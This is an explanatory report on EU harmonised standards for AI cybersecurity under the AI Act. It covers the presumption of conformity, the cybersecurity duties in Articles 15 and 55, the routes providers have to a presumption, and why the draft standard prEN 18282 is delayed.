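# Harmonised European standards for AI cybersecurity and the presumption of conformity

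## What a harmonised standard is and what it does in law

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a recognised European standards body writes, at the request of the European Commission (the EU's executive), to support a particular EU law. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal (known as citation), authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal duties it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. This is called the presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards have long existed for toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, has had one since October 2026, but it covers quality management. The cybersecurity standard is still a draft.

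### The division of labour since 1985

The EU once wrote technical detail into its legislation, product by product. In a resolution of 7 May 1985, the Council (1985), which represents the member states' governments, endorsed a different method, the New Approach, partly to stop the spread of long technical directives for single products. Under this method, legislation sets only "essential requirements", such as the safety a product has to offer, and standards bodies write specifications that would satisfy them. The specifications are voluntary, but national authorities must presume that a product made in accordance with them meets the essential requirements. A producer that does not follow the specifications must prove conformity itself.

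For example, EU law requires that a toy for children under three, and any part that comes off it, be too big to swallow or inhale. The law doesn't specify a size, but the European toy standard EN 71-1 provides a test. The tester puts the part, without squashing it, into a cylinder a little over three centimetres wide, and the toy fails if the part fits entirely inside in any position. A toymaker that applies the cited standards throughout can declare conformity itself. It may use another method, but an outside body must then examine the toy.

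### Who writes the standards and who approves them

Three organisations can write harmonised standards: CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation), CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart) and ETSI, which works mainly on telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose members are the national standards organisations. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which drafts the standards for the AI Act. According to the European Commission's FAQ on AI standards, experts from industry, universities and civil society apply to join the committee through their national standards organisation.

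The European Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, a formal decision that names the legal requirements the standards have to support. After the standards are drafted, it reviews the finished text and decides whether to cite it. During drafting it mostly observes, a role it described in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. Seven Commission officials followed JTC 21 as observers without a vote. Five of them came from a unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models and helps to implement the rest of the Act. The AI Office also has the main role in reviewing the standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with the technical substance of the drafting, provided that the drafters respect the procedure and the content fits the law.

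So private committees write texts with public effects, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on the consequences. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how such standards are developed. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts both rulings but holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, and that the public therefore has no comparable claim to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions.

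The line may be in the wrong place, since the important decisions come before citation. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the drafters will have to make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. Deciding how much security is enough is arguably the same kind of choice, because more protection costs some people money and less leaves others exposed. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness at the organisations that write the AI standards in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

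### What the presumption does, and where it stops

Article 40 of the AI Act extends the presumption of conformity to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models that conform to a cited standard or to parts of one. Without the presumption, a provider (the Act's word for a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market) must be able to show that it complies. The European Commission writes in its FAQ that the presumption shifts the burden to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity.

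A standard gives no presumption of conformity until it is cited in the Official Journal, regardless of its quality or how closely a provider follows it. For example, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reported the publication of the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 30 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, the standard gained legal effect only on 14 October, after the Commission's decision had appeared in the Official Journal. For more than two months, a provider could follow the published standard without gaining the presumption.

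Under Article 40 of the AI Act, harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover" the duties in question. EN 71-1 deals with mechanical hazards, so a toy that passes the cylinder test is not presumed to meet the rules on lead in paint. Similarly, a provider that follows EN 18286 has a presumption about its quality management system but not about whether an attacker can corrupt its model. The Commission says in its FAQ that every cited AI Act standard will carry an annex matching its clauses to the legal duties behind them. Readers can use that annex to check what a provider's claim of compliance with a harmonised standard covers.

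Authorities can also overturn the presumption. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission somewhat loosely described manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". In its FAQ, it says authorities may still disprove conformity, which fits the original design better. The Council's guidelines let a member state take a dangerous product off the market even if its certificates were in order. The state then had to tell the Commission why, and the possible reasons included that the manufacturer had applied the standard incorrectly or that there was "a shortcoming in the standards themselves". For example, the toymaker is at fault if a part that should have failed the test breaks off a toy, but if the part properly passes and children still choke on it, the test cylinder is the wrong size. Today, a member state or the European Parliament can separately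 lodge a formal objection to a defective standard after its citation. The Commission then keeps the reference in the Official Journal, restricts it or withdraws it.

The strength of this protection depends on how easily an authority can find the fault. An inspector who doubts a toy can buy one in a shop and test it in the cylinder, but one who doubts the security of an AI model needs the provider's records or access to machines in the provider's data centres. The presumption is equally rebuttable in law for both products, but it is much harder to rebut in practice for the model, so more depends on the standard being right in the first place.

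### Two cybersecurity duties

According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. This creates two groups with separate cybersecurity duties. An AI system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring or hiring, or in certain regulated products. A general-purpose model with systemic risk is a highly capable model that can perform many different tasks, and whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale damage because many other products build on it. The models behind the leading chatbots are the obvious candidates.

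Article 15(5) sets out the cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance", and the technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The paragraph also names attacks specific to AI. An attacker may plant false examples in the training data (data poisoning), tamper with ready-made components that the developer trains on top of (model poisoning), or craft inputs that make the model err (adversarial examples). The list also includes confidentiality attacks, which aim to extract secret information, and flaws in the model. The provider needs measures to prevent, detect and respond to these threats, among other things, but only "where appropriate".

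The duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk is much shorter. Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires their providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 does not list specific attacks. Covering the infrastructure matters because the most valuable thing to steal is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Conventional cybersecurity, meaning the protection of networks, servers, accounts and premises, is therefore more important here than in Article 15(5), which focuses mainly on manipulation of the system's behaviour.

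One company can owe both duties. The Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 114*) applies the protection to a model whether the provider offers it by itself or embeds it in a system or product. A developer that builds a hiring tool on its own frontier model would have to secure the tool under Article 15 and the model under Article 55. Evidence that it had met one duty would not prove that it had met the other. For example, tests showing that no applicant can trick the tool with a doctored CV would not show whether an employee could steal the model's weights.

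The two duties also apply from different dates. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, partly because the standards were late. JTC 21's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, addresses high-risk systems but not the Article 55 duty, which already binds providers. For now, those providers can rely on a voluntary code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

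### What an auditor would need

An audit has four parts: a claim, a criterion, evidence and a verdict. The toymaker claims that no part of the toy can choke a small child. The criterion is that no part fits inside the cylinder. The evidence is the tester's record of trying each part in the cylinder, and the verdict comes from comparing that record with the criterion. A second tester with the same toy and the same cylinder should reach the same verdict, regardless of either tester's opinions.

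Suppose that a bank's credit-scoring system is audited under Article 15(5), and the provider claims that its defences are appropriate. Testers submit a thousand applications with small, deliberate distortions, and twelve of them turn a refusal into a loan. Article 15(5) gives no number to compare that result with, and no method for finding one, so it does not settle whether the system passes. Or suppose that a hired team spends two weeks trying to reach the weights of a general-purpose model and fails. The model's protection may be adequate against a criminal gang but hopeless against a state intelligence service with years to spend, and Article 55(1)(d) does not specify which of them the provider has to keep out. Because neither article specifies what "appropriate" or "adequate" should be measured against, two competent auditors could disagree without either having made a mistake.

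People who have tried to turn Article 15 into working instructions have run into this gap. An engineering guide to the article, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act does not clearly define the levels it demands. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, divides its checks into yes-or-no items and items that call for judgement in context. Whether cybersecurity test evidence exists, such as a report of a simulated attack, is a yes-or-no item, so an auditor can tick it even if the report shows serious failures. Whether the protections are "strong and appropriate" is a matter of judgement. This is the item that bears on security, and it has no agreed answer. The Act offers little further help. Under Article 15(2), the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant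 performance metrics", but the provision does not name cybersecurity.

This departs from the original design. The Council wanted essential requirements precise enough for certification bodies to certify products straight away, even "in the absence of standards", which were meant only to make compliance easier. It is hard to see how anyone could certify a model against the word "adequate" alone. The looser wording can be defended, and the Council itself accepted that the degree of detail would depend on the subject matter. Attacks on AI change faster than legislation, so a fixed threshold in the Act might have been out of date before it applied. A level of protection that suits a frontier model would also be excessive for a small firm's CV-sorting tool. These reasons explain why the law contains no criterion, but one is still needed. If the standard does not supply it, the provider has to,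 and the provider's auditor would then be checking the company against its own opinion of what is enough.

A harmonised standard for AI cybersecurity could supply the criterion these duties lack, as the cylinder does for the toy. It could, for instance, name the attackers that a system has to withstand, the tests to run and the results that count as failure. Or it could require the provider to assess its risks, choose measures it considers suitable and keep a record of having done so, in which case an auditor would confirm that the record exists. Either text would confer the same presumption once the Commission had cited it, but under the weaker one the authorities would have to disprove a claim that nobody had properly tested.

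## Working out which duty applies and which route leads to a presumption

Before a provider can claim a presumption of conformity on cybersecurity, it has to classify its product, find the routes that the AI Act offers for that class, check whether any of them is available yet, and find out who will examine the claim. The text to work from is the Act as amended in July 2026, which some official pages did not yet reflect. The European Commission's *Article 43* page, for instance, still carried the old wording on regulated products, below a notice saying that the legislators had since changed it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows additions in green and deletions in red.

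### Step 1: classify the product

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and biometrics (identifying or sorting people by their faces, voices or other bodily traits). A provider may argue that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. According to the law firm Cooley, the provider must still register such a system in an EU database. This exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics.

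A system can also be high-risk through product law, typically as a safety component of a toy, a medical device or another regulated product. The European Parliament and Council narrowed this group in the Digital Omnibus. Features that serve only convenience or efficiency do not count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health or safety. AI safety components in machinery can still be high-risk, but Article 15 no longer applies to them directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where it will limit the Act's requirements, possibly including Article 15, for products whose own legislation protects people at least as well.

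A general-purpose model falls under Article 55 if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to meet this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models. If a model is in neither group, its provider has no cybersecurity duty under Article 55, but a high-risk system built on that model must still meet Article 15.

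### Step 2: for a high-risk system, look for an open route

The main route is a cited harmonised standard under Article 40, and the Commission has asked for one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists cybersecurity as the eighth of ten subjects. The standard must cover every element of Article 15(5) and, "where applicable", include testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", which the article itself lacks. If the standard leaves out part of the duty, its annex must record the gap so that nobody claims a presumption for the missing part. The Commission has not yet cited a cybersecurity standard, so this route is not currently available.

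Article 41 lets the Commission write technical rules itself, called common specifications, which carry the same presumption as a cited standard. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the standards bodies must first have refused a request, missed its deadline or delivered something deficient. There must also be no cited standard and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. The 2025 request set a deadline of 31 August 2025, which passed without a cybersecurity standard, so the Commission could already point to the delay. The second condition is the obstacle, because a citation remains in prospect as long as work on prEN 18282 continues. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications at that stage. It would reconsider if the finished standards fell short, and it might issue guidance in the meantime, but guidance would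 not create a presumption.

Common specifications would constrain providers more than a harmonised standard does. A provider that doesn't follow a harmonised standard only has to show that it meets the law, whereas one that departs from common specifications has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent to them. Common specifications are also temporary, because the Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard for the same requirements.

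A security certificate is another possible route to a presumption. Under Article 42(2), which The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.40-42* summarises, a system certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act (Regulation 2019/881) is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15, but only as far as the certificate covers it. This is a serious limit because European certification grew out of testing hardware and conventional software. The first EU scheme, EUCC, certifies products such as smart cards. An evaluator can confirm that a chip keeps its keys secret without checking whether anyone poisoned the training data of the model that runs on it. The provider would have to show its defences against data poisoning separately.

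The remaining route is the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of hardware and software products that connect to devices or networks. Under a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, high-risk systems that also fall under that regulation count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if they fulfil the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. The rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the European Parliament and Council repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible.

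Article 12(1) sets three conditions: the product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must meet the Act's requirements for those processes, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The third condition makes the route partly circular, because a manufacturer cannot demonstrate a level that Article 15 never specifies. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act may cover much of the conventional cybersecurity, such as access control and updates, but the provider still needs another source for a criterion on adversarial examples.

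The legal effect may also differ slightly. Article 42(3) uses the words "deemed to comply", whereas the other routes create a presumption. An authority that disputed compliance would probably have to challenge whether the conditions were met, for example by showing that the declaration does not demonstrate what is required. Further guidance may follow, since a document on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange documents, lists planned guidelines on how the two acts fit together.

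If none of these routes is open, the provider can still sell its system lawfully, relying on its own evidence.

### Step 3: for a general-purpose model, check whether anyone has requested a standard

Certificates and the Cyber Resilience Act do not provide a presumption of conformity here, because Article 42 applies only to high-risk systems. The remaining routes are harmonised standards and common specifications, and both depend on a standardisation request.

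The Commission has made two requests under the AI Act's programme, which CEN and CENELEC (2025) call M/593 and its amendment M/613. Neither covers general-purpose models. The title of the 2025 decision limits it to "high-risk AI-systems", and the decision names Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, but not Article 55. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gave the range as Articles 10 to 15, which leaves out Article 9 on risk management and also omits Article 55. The decision formally replaced the 2023 request but kept the same scope for the standards, so the earlier request does not cover general-purpose models either.

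The Commission is not known to have made a later request for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus obliges it to make another request, but for standards that help providers comply with the high-risk rules and product legislation together. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported for the news service MLex that the Commission wanted to test the Code of Practice first. He warned that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

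It is unclear whether the Commission may wait that long. Article 40(2), quoted in Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, requires it to issue requests "without undue delay" for the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the general-purpose obligations. The Commission could read "as applicable" as leaving the timing to its judgement, but a critic could reply that the obligations have applied since August 2025, so a request is due. There is a practical reason to wait, because a standard written before anyone knows which protections work could lock in weak ones. But without a request, neither harmonised standards nor common specifications can provide a presumption, since Article 41 allows common specifications only after a request for the same obligations has failed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the presumption as "unique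 to harmonised standards", which overlooks common specifications, although the omission currently makes no difference for general-purpose models.

In the meantime, Article 53(4) lets providers of general-purpose models rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance with their basic duties. Article 55(2) does the same for the extra duties, including cybersecurity, that apply to models with systemic risk. A provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Under Article 101, the Commission must take a provider's commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine.

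The Code does not oblige the AI Office to presume that a provider complies. The Digital Omnibus states in its preamble that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", and gives this as a reason for removing the Commission's power to approve a code by a binding act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. The same passage confirms that providers may rely on a code assessed as adequate. It cites Article 54(2) for this, but that provision concerns companies' representatives in the EU, and the intended reference is almost certainly Article 55(2).

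Providers can rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". Taken literally, this could mean publication by the standards bodies, but they published the quality management standard more than two months before it had legal effect. On that reading, a provider in that interval could no longer have relied on the Code and would not yet have had a presumption of conformity. The Act's preamble suggests a more sensible reading, since it links the presumption to a standard that the AI Office has assessed as suitable.

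### Step 4: find out who checks

For most listed high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. Article 43 assigns points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, to a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design and development process matches that documentation. None of these steps requires the provider to run new attacks on the system. A harmonised standard would change what the provider checks itself against, but it would not bring in an outside checker for these uses.

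A biometric system's provider may choose between internal control and a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state, if it has applied the cited standards in full. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body unless it can apply common specifications instead. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes the notified body's procedure, which is more demanding than internal control. The body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and keeps the management system under surveillance. It can also demand further tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. For systems meant for the police, immigration and asylum authorities or EU institutions, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

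Regulated products follow the procedure in their own legislation, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside check if it applies harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Suppose a toymaker adds an AI safety component that counts as high-risk. It used to be able to declare conformity itself by following the mechanical standard with the test cylinder. Once the AI rules apply to toys, it would have to go to an outside body if there were no harmonised cybersecurity standard to apply.

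A weak standard could do more harm in biometrics and product law than in hiring tools because, as well as shifting the burden of proof, it would remove the only outsider who might have tested the system before its sale.

General-purpose models have no conformity assessment procedure, because Article 43 covers only high-risk systems. Nobody has to certify a frontier model's security before its release. The AI Office supervises these models instead, with enforcement powers that, according to Cooley, apply from 2 August 2026.

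### What a presumption would change for the AI Office

A presumption would change where an inquiry starts and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, but the AI Office's powers would stay the same. The Office can request documents and evaluate a model, including through its source code. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and it can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

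Suppose evaluators start from an ordinary employee's account, reach a server one step away from the model weights, and run out of time. At present, the provider has to explain why protection that let the evaluators get that far is adequate. If the provider had followed a cited standard covering Article 55(1)(d), the AI Office would have to explain why the protection is inadequate. It might find that the provider had misapplied the standard, for instance by giving the account more access than the standard allowed. If the provider had applied the standard correctly, the AI Office would have to argue that the standard itself was defective, which would be awkward because it has the main role in reviewing standards before the Commission cites them.

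The shift would probably matter more when officials are deciding whether to accept a provider's answers or keep asking questions than in a later case about a fine. In a fine case, the Commission would have to prove an infringement anyway, as it does in competition law.

Officials would also have limited means of gathering evidence against the presumption. When the AI Office supervises an AI system that a developer has built on its own model, the Digital Omnibus lets the Office enter business premises in the EU, examine records and question staff. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models include document requests and evaluations, but no inspection of premises. Article 55(1)(d) also requires the provider to protect the model's physical infrastructure, and an evaluation through an interface cannot establish who has physical access to the servers. With a presumption in place, the AI Office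 could have to show that this protection is inadequate without an express right to enter the premises.

### A CV-screening system

Suppose a forty-person company sells software that ranks job applicants, using a general-purpose model licensed from a large developer. Hiring is on the Annex III list, and ranking applicants by their personal characteristics is profiling, so the company cannot use the exemption. It must comply with Article 15(5) from December 2027. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer remains responsible for securing it under Article 55.

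The company cannot do everything alone, because a weakness may lie in the licensed model. Under the amended Article 25(4), the company and the model's developer must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide. Without this help, the smaller company could test whether a doctored CV fools its software but might be unable to find out whether someone had tampered with the model during training.

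The company then looks for a presumption of conformity. The Commission has neither cited a cybersecurity standard nor adopted common specifications, and a certificate for conventional software would not cover attacks specific to AI. The Cyber Resilience Act probably applies if employers install the software on their own computers, but probably not if they use it as a service through a browser. So for now the company has to prepare its own evidence. This would include the results of attacks with doctored CVs and an argument that those results are good enough, which is harder to produce.

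If the Commission cites prEN 18282 in time, the company can follow it and claim a presumption of conformity, but only for cybersecurity. It would need other standards or evidence to show that it meets the requirements for accuracy and data quality. The company would still assess itself under internal control, so a national authority that later doubted the claim might be the first outsider to examine it.

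### A frontier model

If training the licensed model took more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer is already subject to the duty in Article 55(1)(d). No cited standard or common specifications cover that duty, and no existing request could lead to either.

The developer could apply prEN 18282 to the model, and some of the protections might be useful. But even after the standard is cited, this would not create a presumption under Article 55, because the Commission requested the standard for Article 15(5). A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, would not create one either, although the AI Office could treat it as evidence. The developer therefore has to follow the Code of Practice or demonstrate alternative means of compliance. If it chooses the Code, it can accurately tell customers that it uses the Code to demonstrate compliance, but not that authorities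 must presume it complies.

Suppose the developer then launches its own hiring tool on the same model. It has to repeat the procedure for the tool. The tool is high-risk, and the developer would assess it itself. Because one company developed both the model and the tool, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, would supervise the tool. If the tool followed a cited cybersecurity standard, the AI Office would have to prove that the tool was not secure, but the developer would still have to show that the underlying model was.

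## Getting a standard written, and why it is late

The company with the CV-screening tool needs a cited cybersecurity standard by December 2027 if it wants a presumption of conformity. The only candidate, prEN 18282, was still a draft in early December 2026. The Commission had asked for the standard in May 2023 and wanted it by April 2025. The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because of this delay. The standards bodies also responded to it by adopting a shorter procedure that lets them publish a standard before dealing with the comments on it.

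### From request to publication

Work on a standard begins with a standardisation request, which CEN and CENELEC may accept or refuse. After they accepted the AI request, JTC 21 opened a project, called a work item, for each standard it planned and assigned each item to a working group. The cybersecurity item went to Working Group 5. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards organisation, gives 2 October 2024 as the item's starting date.

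Working groups draft in private under confidentiality requirements that cover all ongoing projects, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces to keep outsiders informed about JTC 21. Readers who want details of a particular draft have to ask their national standards organisation.

People outside the committee can comment during the enquiry, when the national organisations open the draft for comment. Each country had twelve weeks to vote and comment on the quality management draft, according to Adam Leon Smith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Seventeen organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21 could comment too. The public usually has less time, presumably because the national organisation has to sort the comments and settle its own position. Lithuania took comments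 on the CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity draft from 15 May to 14 July 2026, and DIN (2026) closed its German consultation a day later.

Suppose a Dutch security researcher reads prEN 18282 during the enquiry and concludes that one of its tests would miss a common way of tampering with training data. She sends a comment to the Dutch standards organisation, which decides whether to submit it. Working Group 5 accepts or rejects each comment from every country and revises the draft. The national organisations then approve or reject the revised text as a whole in a formal vote. If the working group has rejected the researcher's comment, the Dutch organisation can still vote against the standard.

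After a successful vote, CEN and CENELEC ratify the text and publish it. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) lists member organisations from 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Türkiye and the United Kingdom. All of these members would have to adopt the finished text unchanged as a national standard. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard.

### A timetable that kept slipping

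The cybersecurity project started in October 2024, more than sixteen months after the Commission's request and only seven months before the original deadline.

Official sources disagree about the new date for that deadline. The request of June 2025 moved it to 31 August 2025, but Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from JTC 21's secretariat that the Council circulated to national officials in September 2025, gives August 2026. The secretariat's date makes more sense as a working target. According to the catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft, the enquiry on cybersecurity was due to open on 27 August 2025, which left only four days before the earlier date to run a twelve-week enquiry, revise the text and publish it. The committee missed both dates.

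Only the quality management standard has completed the procedure, so it gives some idea of how long the remaining stages take. Its catalogue entry in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date of the vote, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the date of legal effect.

| Stage | Quality management (EN 18286) | Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) |
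|---|---|---|
| Enquiry opened | 30 October 2025 | 7 May 2026 (due 27 August 2025) |
| Public comment closed | 22 January 2026 | Mid-July 2026 in Germany and Lithuania |
| Formal vote closed | 11 June 2026 | No known date |
| Publication | 30 July 2026 | Forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Legal effect | 14 October 2026 | None yet |

The cybersecurity draft therefore entered its enquiry more than eight months late. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, still listed it as under development, along with the drafts on risk management, data quality and bias. CEN and CENELEC are not known to have announced the enquiry's result since then, so it is uncertain whether the national organisations approved the draft and how many changes they wanted.

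The January forecast warrants some caution for the same reason. The catalogue's forecast for the quality management standard was 4 August 2026, and the standard came out five days earlier. But that forecast was made after the vote had closed, only weeks before publication. The cybersecurity forecast was already in the catalogue in June 2026, before the national organisations had finished commenting.

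If the cybersecurity standard took as long from the opening of its enquiry as the quality management standard did, CEN and CENELEC would publish it in early February 2027, and it would take legal effect in late April. Providers would then have about seven months to apply it before the duties begin for the listed uses. This estimate is optimistic in assuming that the Commission would assess a cybersecurity standard as quickly as one about management procedures.

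### The causes that the parties name

JTC 21's secretariat says in its slides that the standards are late because they are technically complex and the first of their kind, because participants from more than twenty countries need time to reach consensus, and because many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The secretariat also asked national organisations to make sure that their comments were "of high quality" and reflected a national consensus, which suggests that some earlier comments had not met these criteria.

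The Commission attributes more of the delay to the committee. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said it was "aware and concerned" about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the problems inside JTC 21. It did not specify those problems, although its review of the drafts in February 2025 had found faults in their level of detail and in how they fitted together.

The Commission also played a part in the delay, though neither account gives it much attention. As the opening of the Commission's 2025 request acknowledges, the 2023 request covered the subjects of a proposed regulation. The final Act was published only in July 2024, fourteen months after that request. Until then, the drafters could not be sure what the article on cybersecurity would require, and a harmonised standard has to match the legal text closely to be cited. The early request probably helped the committee recruit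 experts and start on the common groundwork. But it also set a deadline before the committee had its most important input, the final legal text, so the original deadline was a poor measure of how slowly the committee worked.

The secretariat's point about newcomers also applies to the wider participation that critics of JTC 21 want, because people from outside industry are less likely to have written a standard before. Training them and listening to them both take time. A committee of a dozen experienced engineers from large companies might have met the deadline, but its text would have had a weaker claim to apply to everyone else.

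### The shortcut of October 2025

By autumn 2025, the secretariat expected the first standards in the second half of 2026, but the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Even without further delay, providers would have received the standards at about the time they had to comply, or later.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which manage their standards work, met jointly on 14–16 October 2025 and agreed to depart from the usual procedure in two ways so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026, according to an update from the two organisations. First, JTC 21 was to form a small group of experts, all already active in the committee, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still see each draft and could make final comments before the enquiry. Second, if the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal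 vote and publish. The update does not name the six drafts, but the cybersecurity draft, by then seven weeks overdue for its enquiry, was an obvious candidate.

Under the October decision, skipping the vote also means that JTC 21 will address the comments in the next version of the standard, which it is to start preparing immediately after publication. So if the Dutch researcher is right about the defective test, her correction would come too late for the first edition. If the Commission cited that edition, authorities would have to presume conformity for providers that passed, even though the committee already knew the test was flawed. That presumption would last until the next version had also gone through the procedure and the Commission had acted on it.

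The shortcut also makes the enquiry vote harder for national organisations. Normally, an organisation that broadly supports a draft can vote for it, ask for corrections and check at the formal vote whether they were made. Without that second vote, it has to decide at the enquiry whether a defect is serious enough to justify rejecting the draft and delaying it further. With a legal deadline approaching, most organisations would probably accept fairly serious defects.

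Experts who are already active know the drafts and can work fast, but they are also likely to come from organisations that can pay someone to attend meetings regularly. A consumer group that follows several drafts with one part-time expert would find it harder to win a place in the small drafting group, and would see the text only after the main choices had been made.

CEN and CENELEC described the package as exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests. They also kept the enquiry open to everyone. There is a reasonable case for the shortcut, because an imperfect common test may well be better than hundreds of private ones. The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard with a serious defect, but it would have less time to do so, and a refusal would leave providers without a cited standard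 to rely on.

The boards allowed the formal vote to be skipped but did not require it. The quality management standard seems to have gone through the vote, since its catalogue entry records the close of one. That vote ended about twenty weeks after the standard's enquiry did, which gives a rough idea of how much time skipping the vote could save on the cybersecurity standard.

### The Cyber Resilience Act as a comparison

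The Cyber Resilience Act also needs standards, and the same organisations are writing them with ETSI. The Commission requested 41 standards in February 2025. The first appeared on 18 November 2026, about 21 months after the request, compared with 38 months for the first AI Act standard.

The gap almost disappears if the count starts when each law was published in the Official Journal. The first standard for the AI Act came two years after publication (July 2024 to July 2026), as did the first for the Cyber Resilience Act (November 2024 to November 2026). This supports the view that the premature request explains much of JTC 21's apparent slowness, although comparing two first standards cannot show how long the rest will take.

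The cybersecurity draft also looks slow in its own right, since publication in January 2027 would come two and a half years after the AI Act. The drafters of the Cyber Resilience Act standards could build on decades of practice in access control, updates and vulnerability handling. Working Group 5 had to set requirements for defences against data poisoning and adversarial examples, where practice is much less settled.

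The two sets of standards will also come into use at almost the same time. The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses. A small company whose product falls under both laws may have to learn two new sets of security standards in the same year.

### How the delay changed the law

On 19 November 2025, five weeks after the technical boards had met, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) described the proposal as part of a package meant to reduce burdens on European businesses. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council cite the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. They also cite member states' delays in setting up supervisory authorities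 and arrangements for conformity assessment.

The European Parliament and Council adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for the listed uses would have begun. Providers of those systems gained sixteen months, until 2 December 2027, and providers of systems in regulated products gained one year, until 2 August 2028.

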